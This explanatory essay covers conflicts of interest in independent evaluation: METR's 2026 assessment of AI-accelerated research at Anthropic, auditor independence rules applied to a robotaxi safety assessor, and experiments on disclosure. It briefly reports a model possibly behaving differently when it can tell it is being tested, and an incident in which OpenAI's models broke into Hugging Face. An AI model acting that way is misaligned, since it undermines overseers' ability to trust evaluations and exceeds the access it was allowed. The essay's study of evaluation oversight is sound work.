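The European Commission's AI Office has also considered how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be when they assess models that EU law treats as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this question. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the office has also endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement gives evaluators a reason to adopt the standard and the forum a reason to fix the checklist before regulators come to depend on it.

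## METR's assessment of Anthropic and how it disclosed its conflicts

METR, the non-profit evaluator that had only a short time to test OpenAI's o3, had eleven weeks and far more access at Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the limits Anthropic set on the work. It discloses far more than Waymo did when announcing TÜV SÜD's audit, and these disclosures gave METR's critics much of their material.

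### What METR found

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop models faster than anyone can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

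METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous.

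These ranges leave a lot to the evaluators' judgement. An evaluator who preferred an answer of 1.5 or 2.5 could have found a defensible analysis to support it, much as TÜV SÜD's engineers found a safety threshold that the Brumadinho dam could meet.

### Payment, tokens and shares

| What METR disclosed | What METR did about it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free tokens | Relied on donations for money | Some dependence on Anthropic's goodwill |
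| Anthropic could redact non-public information | Kept the right to say when redactions mattered | Readers cannot check most of the key evidence |
| Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing power | Reported the change | The question is unanswered |
| An evaluator had job talks with Anthropic | Had an unconflicted colleague review the work | Possible bias in matters of judgement |
| Criticising redactions could cost METR future access | Reported the risk | Anthropic still decides whom to admit |

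AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models in tokens, which are small units of text. METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. Such donations provided 38 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

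Free tokens are still a benefit with a market price, and METR calls the amount it uses "significant". Other developers have also supplied tokens, so Anthropic alone could not cut off the supply. Publishing the tokens' value as a share of METR's budget would be a simple improvement, because readers need that figure to judge how much the tokens matter.

Some evaluators would rather charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation, as in larger and older industries. METR avoids the problem Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors, by refusing fees. However, someone else then has to fund the work, and that funder's interests become relevant.

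In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's summary of the disclosures mentions no shares held by METR's team, which is reassuring but weaker than a statement that nobody held any. Operational independence is harder to achieve because METR works with Anthropic's data.

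### Access and redaction

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa. The evaluators saw how unreleased models had scored on benchmarks, read internal measurements from training, and could ask Anthropic's researchers what the numbers meant. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

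Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing an existing finding. But the company presumably knew how it divided its computing power and could predict whether the answer would embarrass it. Anthropic may instead have wanted to protect commercially sensitive information, of which it gives computing power as an example. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know that the question exists.

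Redaction affected the report more. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

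Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive. This reason is plausible and has some bearing on safety, because a method for faster research would help every rival, but a company that wanted to hide something else would give the same reason.

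In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it said it was plausible that the overall factor did exceed 2. Anthropic could presumably have stopped METR from revealing this mildly embarrassing difference, and it counts in the company's favour that it did not.

Redaction makes every other conflict of interest worse because readers who distrust the evaluator can't check its argument against the evidence. Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argued for publishing such evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wrote that this lets outsiders tell which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Outsiders would still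 have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR acknowledged that readers of its Anthropic assessment had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Redaction need not be this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject of the November assessment was more sensitive, because evidence of how fast research is moving also shows how to speed it up. A reviewer with no tie to either side could have read the redacted passages and reported whether they supported METR's conclusion. This would have protected the secrets almost as well and given readers a second opinion.

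### The evaluator who was offered a job

The evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed the talks, although AEF-1's checklist did not require it to, and had a colleague without that conflict review the evaluator's work.

METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any it has not mitigated. Its policy also includes the test that Bak-Coleman applied to the forum's members, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

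This is a demanding test of whether METR appears independent. The imagined outsider knows all the facts, so METR can't pass by hiding the worst details, and it doesn't fail merely because a vague rumour sounds bad. The word "reasonable" excludes people who would distrust METR whatever it did, and "materially" excludes trivial ties. The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself, and people who trust their colleagues tend to imagine an outsider who trusts them too. METR could reduce this bias by describing the conflict to a few actual outsiders and asking for their judgement.

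Several facts support trusting the assessment as much as before. The evaluator turned the job down, so by the time METR published, no future salary or shares depended on pleasing Anthropic. A colleague checked the work, and the team behind METR's conclusions was willing to report its disagreements. It is also unclear which finding would have helped the evaluator's candidacy, since a high estimate might have impressed Anthropic's researchers but alarmed its lawyers. Bero and Grundy would hesitate to call an interest a conflict when nobody can predict which way it would bias the work.

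One reason to trust the assessment less is that the evaluator worked on it while the job was still possible. Declining the job later could not make up for a question left unasked in an interview. The bias could also have had a predictable direction, towards whatever Anthropic's staff believed. METR's conclusions did end up close to the company's. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An outsider would expect this agreement if both sides were right, but also if one had deferred to the other.

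The team was also so small that one full-time person would have been up to 40 percent of it. A reviewer can recalculate a trend in benchmark scores, but cannot easily repeat an interview or recover evidence that a colleague chose not to pursue. The claim that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration does not rest on a simple calculation that a reviewer could redo.

Under this test, therefore, a reasonable outsider who knew about the review would have little reason to trust the benchmark trend less, but should trust the 80 percent estimate somewhat less if the candidate had helped to form it. To decide whether that loss of trust was material, the outsider would need to know when the talks began, which parts the candidate worked on, and whether the reviewer repeated the analysis or only read it. Bot Mutiny's account does not include these details.

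If the evaluator had stepped aside on the day the job talks began, that would have resolved the conflict, but the team would have lost perhaps a third of its remaining effort. Anthropic could have prevented the conflict with less disruption by not discussing jobs with its evaluators until they had published. Bak-Coleman blames METR and its standard, but Anthropic also took part in the talks and knew that the evaluator was assessing it.

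### Publication before the share listing

Bak-Coleman calls METR's work "the pre-IPO assessment", meaning that it came before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The dates are close together.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its Risk Report; METR starts work there on the 12th |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes embedding evaluators and names METR as an example |
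| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has employee-like access |
| 29 October | METR's period of work at Anthropic ends |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic discusses AI-accelerated research in an amended S-1 |

An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. An amended S-1 follows an earlier version, so Anthropic had already started the process. Its valuation was then unusually sensitive to news because investors were about to price its shares. Existing shareholders, including staff with equity, stood to gain or lose money depending on investors' impression of the company. METR had no obvious financial stake in the share price, but an evaluator considering a job at Anthropic might have had one if the pay included shares.

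The findings could have moved that price in either direction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many investors would want shares in such a company. The finding also supported Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down.

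In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have described the acceleration more informatively than "less than two", because one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a figure of 1.97. An investor could read this as a sign that regulators, or Anthropic's own safety policy, might soon restrict the company.

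Five days later, Anthropic stated in the amended S-1 that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The company had moved closer to METR's view without conceding that the July models had met the threshold. It may have reached this position without METR's help, but investors did get the information in a legal filing.

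Bot Mutiny reports no attempt by Anthropic to change METR's conclusions or delay publication. Anthropic's market value could still influence the evidence through the redactions. The company withheld details of bottlenecks and forecasts from competitors, and those details would also have interested anyone valuing its shares.

### What a critical finding is worth as evidence

METR had criticised Anthropic before. In March, its primary disagreement with the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was that the results might be weaker if the model could tell it was being tested (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The problems it cited included a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions.

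The November team's approach was consistent with this. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Anthropic also gave METR deeper access three months after the May criticism, which suggests that the criticism did not end METR's role as an assessor. One friendly response does not guarantee another, though, and METR still warned readers that criticising redactions might affect future access.

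A rough calculation shows how much a critical finding should raise an outsider's confidence in METR's independence. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish a deserved criticism 90 percent of the time, and an evaluator softened by a conflict of interest would do so 60 percent of the time. An outsider who initially saw a 50 percent chance that METR was independent should raise it to 60 percent after one such criticism, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A second criticism would raise it to about 69 percent, if the two were unrelated.

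The headline finding in November is weaker evidence of METR's independence because it was partly good news for Anthropic. If an evaluator that softened its findings would have published it 85 percent of the time, its publication would raise the probability that METR was independent from 50 percent to only 51 percent. The May review is much better evidence, because it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from being told that its argument was inadequate.

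These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out a more awkward case, in which an evaluator publishes a real criticism that is milder than the evidence warrants. METR reported a rate of about 2 and allowed for 3. If the redacted evidence supported 3, the report would still look frank, and readers couldn't tell that it was too mild.

### Friends, spouses and donors

METR's critics had doubted its independence before the assessment came out. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, published by Axios on 18 September, Curi (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Others pointed to ties between people at METR and the effective altruism movement. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging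 Face was married to Paul Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

METR replied that it took no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The answer about funding does not address marriage or friendship, and the answer about timing is relevant but incomplete. METR published its report on the incident on 26 August, and Axios reported the appointment on 9 September. Boards usually discuss an appointment before announcing it, so an outsider would want to know when those discussions began and whether the investigator knew about them. The same question arises about the evaluator's job talks with Anthropic.

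AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people from the leading companies were well suited to evaluate models. This is a fair reason for METR to hire a former Anthropic employee, but a weaker reason to assign that person to an assessment of Anthropic straight away. METR can recruit the expertise without doing so.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to be as independent as a financial auditor. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

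The comparison is useful for deciding which staff to assign to an assessment. METR could ask its staff about past relationships and shared homes, and keep people with such ties off the assessment. The comparison is a weaker reason to disqualify the whole organisation, unless the ties are so common that METR could not staff a team without them. Nobody has published a count of these ties, and METR would be the obvious organisation to publish one.

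Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic could still revoke METR's authority even if METR moved to another office or replaced its donors.

The criticism of METR's donors is harder to assess. In a post on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR depends on foundations made rich by Anthropic stock, chiefly Good Ventures, whose holding Bass put at more than $7.7 billion. The post is a partisan attack, and its claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll conflicts with METR's account of its funding. METR's list of supporters does not name Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from several donors.

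METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but that ban alone would not stop an outside investor with a large holding in Anthropic from donating. A share listing could make such a holding much easier to sell, so the donor would have a direct interest in how investors received METR's report. METR could answer the allegation by publishing its largest donors' AI investments with each assessment, including those of donors who give through the pooled funds.

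## How to state a conflict and argue that it is acceptable

Readers of METR's assessment learned that an evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic, but could not tell how much the talks mattered. A conflict-of-interest statement is more useful if it also explains what the assessor did about the conflict, how others can check this, and how much of the conflict remains. UL 4600 requires assessors to disclose conflicts, and the British code calls for them to justify their independence in writing. Financial auditors have a method for deciding what to write.

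### The auditors' method

The method comes from IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). IESBA is an international board that sets ethical rules for accountants. Under its code, accountants identify each threat to their judgement, decide whether it is at an acceptable level, deal with it if it is not, and reassess it when the facts change.

In a hypothetical example, an assessor at a robotaxi company earns $250,000 a year and owns company shares worth $100,000, or 40 percent of a year's pay. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date writes the assessor's annual review. The assessor hopes for promotion and has six weeks to report on whether the car is safe enough to launch.

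| IESBA's threat | What it means | Where to look in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences judgement | The shares and the hoped-for promotion |
| Self-review | People judge their own or a colleague's earlier work too kindly | Any part of the car the assessor helped to design |
| Advocacy | People promote the company's position until they lose objectivity | Any talk in which the assessor told a regulator that the car was safe |
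| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes people too sympathetic | Friendships with the engineers |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters people from being objective | The manager's review and the deadline |

The list is useful mainly because it prompts questions an assessor might not think of. This assessor would probably have declared the shares without it, but might have forgotten the talk to a regulator. Suppose the assessor has checked and has nothing to declare under self-review, advocacy or familiarity.

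Under IESBA's code, a threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the accountant is still following the code's principles. METR's test is similar. IESBA's outsider need not be an accountant, but knows enough to evaluate the decision and weighs everything the accountant knew or should have known. The combined effect of several threats also counts, so four conflicts that each look tolerable may together be unacceptable.

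If a threat is too large, the accountant has to remove its cause, apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. IESBA defines a safeguard as an action that effectively reduces the threat to an acceptable level. Training, professional discipline and complaint systems are only background conditions that can affect how large a threat is, so a company that answers a question about an assessor's shares by describing its ethics training has not applied a safeguard.

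IESBA prohibits some interests regardless of the accountant's judgement. Audit firms, the members of an audit team and their immediate families may not directly own any shares in the company under audit. They may own shares indirectly, for example through a fund they do not control, only if the amount is immaterial. The audit fee may not depend on the result. A firm may not base a key audit partner's evaluation or pay on success in selling other services to the partner's client.

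The rules on dependence on one client are milder than those on owning shares in a client. If a client of public importance supplies more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must normally stop auditing that client. The difference is sensible because auditors can sell their shares without losing any skill, but a firm can't do without clients.

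These bans apply to outside auditors, whereas UL 4600 lets an employee assess the car. An employee can't remove every interest in the employer, but the bans are a good guide to which ones to remove first. For accountants who work inside companies, IESBA also gives examples of improper pressure, including "unrealistic deadlines" and pressure to suppress internal audit reports with adverse findings.

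Under the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *3031 Independence* (2019), the person leading an audit records a threat to independence in an "exception report", which describes the work, the threat, the safeguards and why they are enough. An internal ethics specialist then reviews the plan, and the person with the conflict should not start work until the safeguards are in place. A safety assessor's report could usefully add evidence that each safeguard works, who accepts the remaining conflict, and which events would prompt a new review.

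### The shares

Suppose a "no" would delay the launch and cut the share price by a quarter. The assessor would then lose $25,000, about five weeks' pay. The company buys back the shares before the assessor sees the safety case, although it could argue that nobody would approve a dangerous car for so little. It does so because participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their own side with only a few dollars at stake, and because an outside auditor could not keep the shares at all.

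The complete entry, including the claim and the argument for it, could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | "On 1 March I owned company shares worth $100,000, or 40 percent of my yearly pay. A delayed launch might have cost me $25,000. I sold all of them on 8 March, before I saw the safety case." |
| Safeguard | The company buys the shares and pays cash in place of new ones until a year after the report |
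| Claim | The assessor no longer gains or loses when the company's value changes |
| Argument | Nobody in the assessor's household has shares, options or a promise of either |
| Evidence | The share register, the new pay letter and a signed household declaration |
| Residual conflict | The assessor still needs the company to survive in order to keep a salary |
| Who accepts it | The outside body that confirms the assessor's independence under UL 4600 |
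| What reopens it | A new grant, a relative's purchase of shares, or a bonus tied to the company's value |

The company's directors are a poor choice to accept the residual conflict, since they probably own shares themselves.

A critic could object that the company might later reward a favourable finding with a large grant of shares. The pay letter only partly addresses this, because it expires after a year and would not cover an unspoken promise. The assessor could also agree to report any grant to the outside body for three years, which would make such a reward easier to notice. The sale price is another weak point, because the sale is partly a gift if the company pays the assessor more than it pays other employees who sell. The register therefore needs to show both prices.

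A private company might refuse to buy the shares, or might prevent employees from selling recent shares, as OpenAI did in 2025. The claim in the table would then be false, and the assessor should not do the work, even if every other entry is in order.

### The deadline

The assessor has six weeks, or 30 working days, and sets aside five to write the report, which leaves 25. The assessment plan calls for 40 days of examination, 24 for the twelve most serious hazards and 16 for everything else. The assessor can give these figures in the disclosure: "I have 25 days for work that I expect to take 40, and if I finish late, people will blame me for delaying the launch."

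As a safeguard, the company hires a second assessor for 20 days. Together, the two assessors have 45 days, five more than they need. The company also agrees that any delay in delivering documents will delay the report by the same amount, and that the car cannot launch until the assessors have examined the whole safety case. The claim is that the launch date will not determine how much of the system the assessors examine. A reader can check this by comparing the signed plan with a log of when documents arrived and a list of what the assessors examined.

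The ISA Working Group suggests that the plan identify everything the assessor depends on the client for and provide a way to raise a concern with people more senior than the assessor's usual contacts. In this example, the chair of the board's safety committee accepts the residual conflict in writing before the work starts, because only somebody above the launch programme can move the date.

This argument has a flaw, because the assessor knew about the six weeks when estimating the 40 days and may have planned a smaller examination to avoid a dispute. To test this, the second assessor can make a separate estimate from the list of hazards without knowing the launch date. If that estimate is 60 days, the plan is probably too thin. The ISA Working Group mentions that time pressure on the people writing a safety case may make serious errors more likely, so a safety case rushed to meet the developers'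 own deadline may need a longer assessment.

The question of whether the conflict is acceptable would reopen if documents arrived more than five days late, the software underwent a major change, or the launch date moved earlier. The remaining problem is the discomfort of holding up colleagues, which no plan can remove.

The second assessor also needs a record of conflicts. According to IESBA (2025), the code's new provisions for auditors on using the work of an external expert take effect on 15 December 2026.

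### The promotion

The disclosure "I hope for promotion" is too vague to act on. A better one would be: "I intend to apply for the post of head of vehicle safety next year. The head of engineering, who runs the launch programme, normally sits on the selection panel."

The company can replace the head of engineering on the promotion panel with somebody who has no part in the launch. It can also have an outside engineer grade the assessor's working papers with the conclusion removed, and tell the panel to use that grade. The company can then claim that a "no" would not reduce the assessor's chance of promotion, because the panel members have nothing to gain from a "yes" and have a measure of the assessor's skill that does not depend on the finding.

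The list of panel members and the grade are easy to check, but they don't show how the panel decides. The company could compare the careers of assessors who approved launches with those of assessors who refused, but few companies have enough assessors for a reliable comparison. If three of six who approved won promotion and one of four who refused did, chance could easily explain the difference. The outside engineer may also guess the conclusion from the papers, and panel members may hear about it at lunch.

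The residual conflict is therefore larger than the one left after the sale of the shares. The outside body could still reasonably accept it, provided a second person repeats some of the assessor's most important judgements. The body would have to reconsider if the panel changed or the assessor applied for a job in the launch programme.

### The manager, where the argument fails

The assessor's disclosure reads, "My manager will receive a $60,000 bonus if the car launches on time. My manager also writes my annual review, which can change my pay by up to $25,000."

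Suppose the company wants to keep this arrangement because a reorganisation would take months. As safeguards, the manager signs a promise to ignore the finding when writing the review, and the personnel department countersigns the review. The company offers both documents as evidence for its claim that the manager's bonus will not affect the assessor's pay.

A manager who broke the promise could produce the same two documents, so they are not evidence that the promise was kept. The review might criticise the assessor's "communication" or "teamwork", and the personnel department could not tell whether this was fair. Boeing's certifiers faced the same problem of proof.

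The promise would be inadequate even if the manager kept it. The review comes months after the finding, so the assessor has to decide what to write without knowing what the manager will do. An assessor who fears a bad review already has a reason to soften the report.

The residual conflict is nearly as large as the original one, and nobody should accept it. The failure also weakens two of the other arguments, because a manager who wants the launch might refuse the extra days for the deadline or speak to the promotion panel. Separate reviewers for each entry might all miss this, so one person should read the whole record and judge the conflicts together.

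The company can still remove the cause. IESBA gives the example of rearranging duties so that the accountant no longer works with the person who applies the pressure. Here, the chair of the safety committee could take over the assessor's review before the work begins. Cancelling the manager's bonus would help less, because the manager might still win promotion for launching on time. A rule at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada would have exposed the problem early. It counts anyone who supervises the leader of an audit, or recommends the leader's pay, as a member of the audit team and requires them to be independent too.

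If the company refuses to make any change, the assessor should decline the work and send the reasons to the outside body, so that any successor has to answer them. Some public auditors in Canada cannot legally withdraw, but they can describe in a public report the circumstances that would have made a private auditor withdraw.

### Statements that a reader can check

An easy way to test a sentence in a conflict statement is to ask what would prove it false. Nothing would disprove "our staff are professionals", because the company could say it after any outcome.

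| Weak statement | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| "Our staff are professionals." | "From 8 March until the report, neither assessor nor anyone in their households owned shares in the company or a competitor." |
| "The assessor had enough time." | "We planned 40 days of examination and spent 38. We did not examine the two hazards listed below." |
| "The assessor reports independently." | "The chair of the safety committee reviews the assessor's work and pay. The chair receives no launch bonus." |
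| "We manage all conflicts carefully." | "The outside body rejected our first plan on 3 March. We changed the reporting line on 6 March." |

If a checkable statement is false, a journalist, a regulator or a colleague could discover it. But a checkable statement may look worse than a weak one, since it admits that two hazards went unexamined. A company that fears this comparison has a reason to be vague, so a regulator or standard would have to require the details.

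Privacy limits how much an assessor can publish. The Canadian office keeps exception reports out of the audit file because they contain personal information, and employees list their assets on its annual declaration without giving values. Leaving out values protects employees but makes the size of a conflict hard to judge. An assessor could publish the shares as a percentage of pay, as in this example, and give the exact amounts only to the outside body.

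### What disclosure achieves

Each of these records starts with a disclosure, and many organisations stop there. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure alone can make advice worse.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students and made each one an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a suggested value.

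One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50. For about half of them, the estimator saw a note in large bold type below the suggestion that explained how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
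|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, but the gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew by only about $2.50. Their errors were 30 percent larger than those of estimators who saw no disclosure, and they earned 21 percent less, although the difference in earnings was not quite statistically significant.

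Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Most people underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess closer to the truth, which is probably why a hidden conflict did not increase the estimators' errors. Cain therefore also measured errors against the average private estimate of the advisers who had no conflict. By that measure, the errors were $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one, so disclosure still made the estimates worse.

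In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,000.

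*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, or they may feel free to give biased advice because the other person has been warned. The second explanation is more worrying for safety assessment. An assessor who had declared the $100,000 in shares and kept them might worry less about being biased because the launch committee knew about them.

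Disclosure's effect on advisers has been replicated more consistently than its effect on the people they advise. The entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists one repetition of the 2011 work, run by Sunita Sah, and classes it as successful. Sah again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that recipients' estimates became less accurate.

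### When disclosure helps

Other experiments found that disclosure improved advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three sets of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could gain or lose a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could lower or raise bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm in their setting was to put clients or themselves first.

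Cain and Banker object that disclosure mostly worked where the adviser was plainly lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for example, bad advice fell outside a known range, and any adviser the recipient chose to punish was certain to be penalized. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their advice, and often they did. Cain co-wrote the original studies and so has a reputation at stake, but the objection is a good one.

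Safety assessors report facts that somebody can check, such as whether they watched a brake test, and make judgements that an honest person could get wrong, such as whether a weakness is minor. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help when somebody also repeats part of the assessment, as the researchers in Gujarat did, because a biased assessor then runs a real risk of being caught. The written statement should name the person who will do this and the parts they will repeat.

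Disclosure can also lead people to give up a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first replicated the earlier result with a new task in which advisers helped strangers guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

The researchers then let a new group of advisers choose how to earn their money. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the pay that created a conflict, compared with 33 percent when they would have to disclose it. On average, advice was 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 dots too high without it. The share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14 percent without disclosure to 35 percent with it. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict without disclosure and 16 percent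 did when disclosure was compulsory.

The timing of the statement therefore matters. If the robotaxi assessor has to publish the shareholding before the work starts, both the assessor and the company have a reason to make sure the shares are sold first. If the statement appears only with the final report, the assessor can no longer avoid the conflict, like the advisers who had no choice. Disclosure will probably also help more with the shares than with the manager, because the assessor can sell the shares but cannot replace the manager.

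### Who reads the statement

A reader who learns of a conflict may still find it awkward to reject the advice. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest. According to Cain and Banker, the pressure weakens when people can decline the advice away from the adviser. A launch committee should therefore discuss an assessor's conflicts without the assessor in the room.

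Some readers take a disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more. In the experiment in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, people discounted advice more heavily when the disclosure also mentioned that the law required it. An assessor working under UL 4600 could likewise begin the statement with "The standard requires me to disclose the following", which would make the disclosure look less like a personal favour to the reader.

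Even a careful reader can't tell from a disclosure alone how much to discount an assessor's judgement. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, point out that much earlier research treated having a conflict as if it meant giving biased advice. An assessor with shares in the company may approve a car that is in fact safe. A committee could therefore delay a safe car by distrusting every such approval, or launch an unsafe one by ignoring the shares. It would do better to ask someone without shares to repeat the judgements on which the approval depends.
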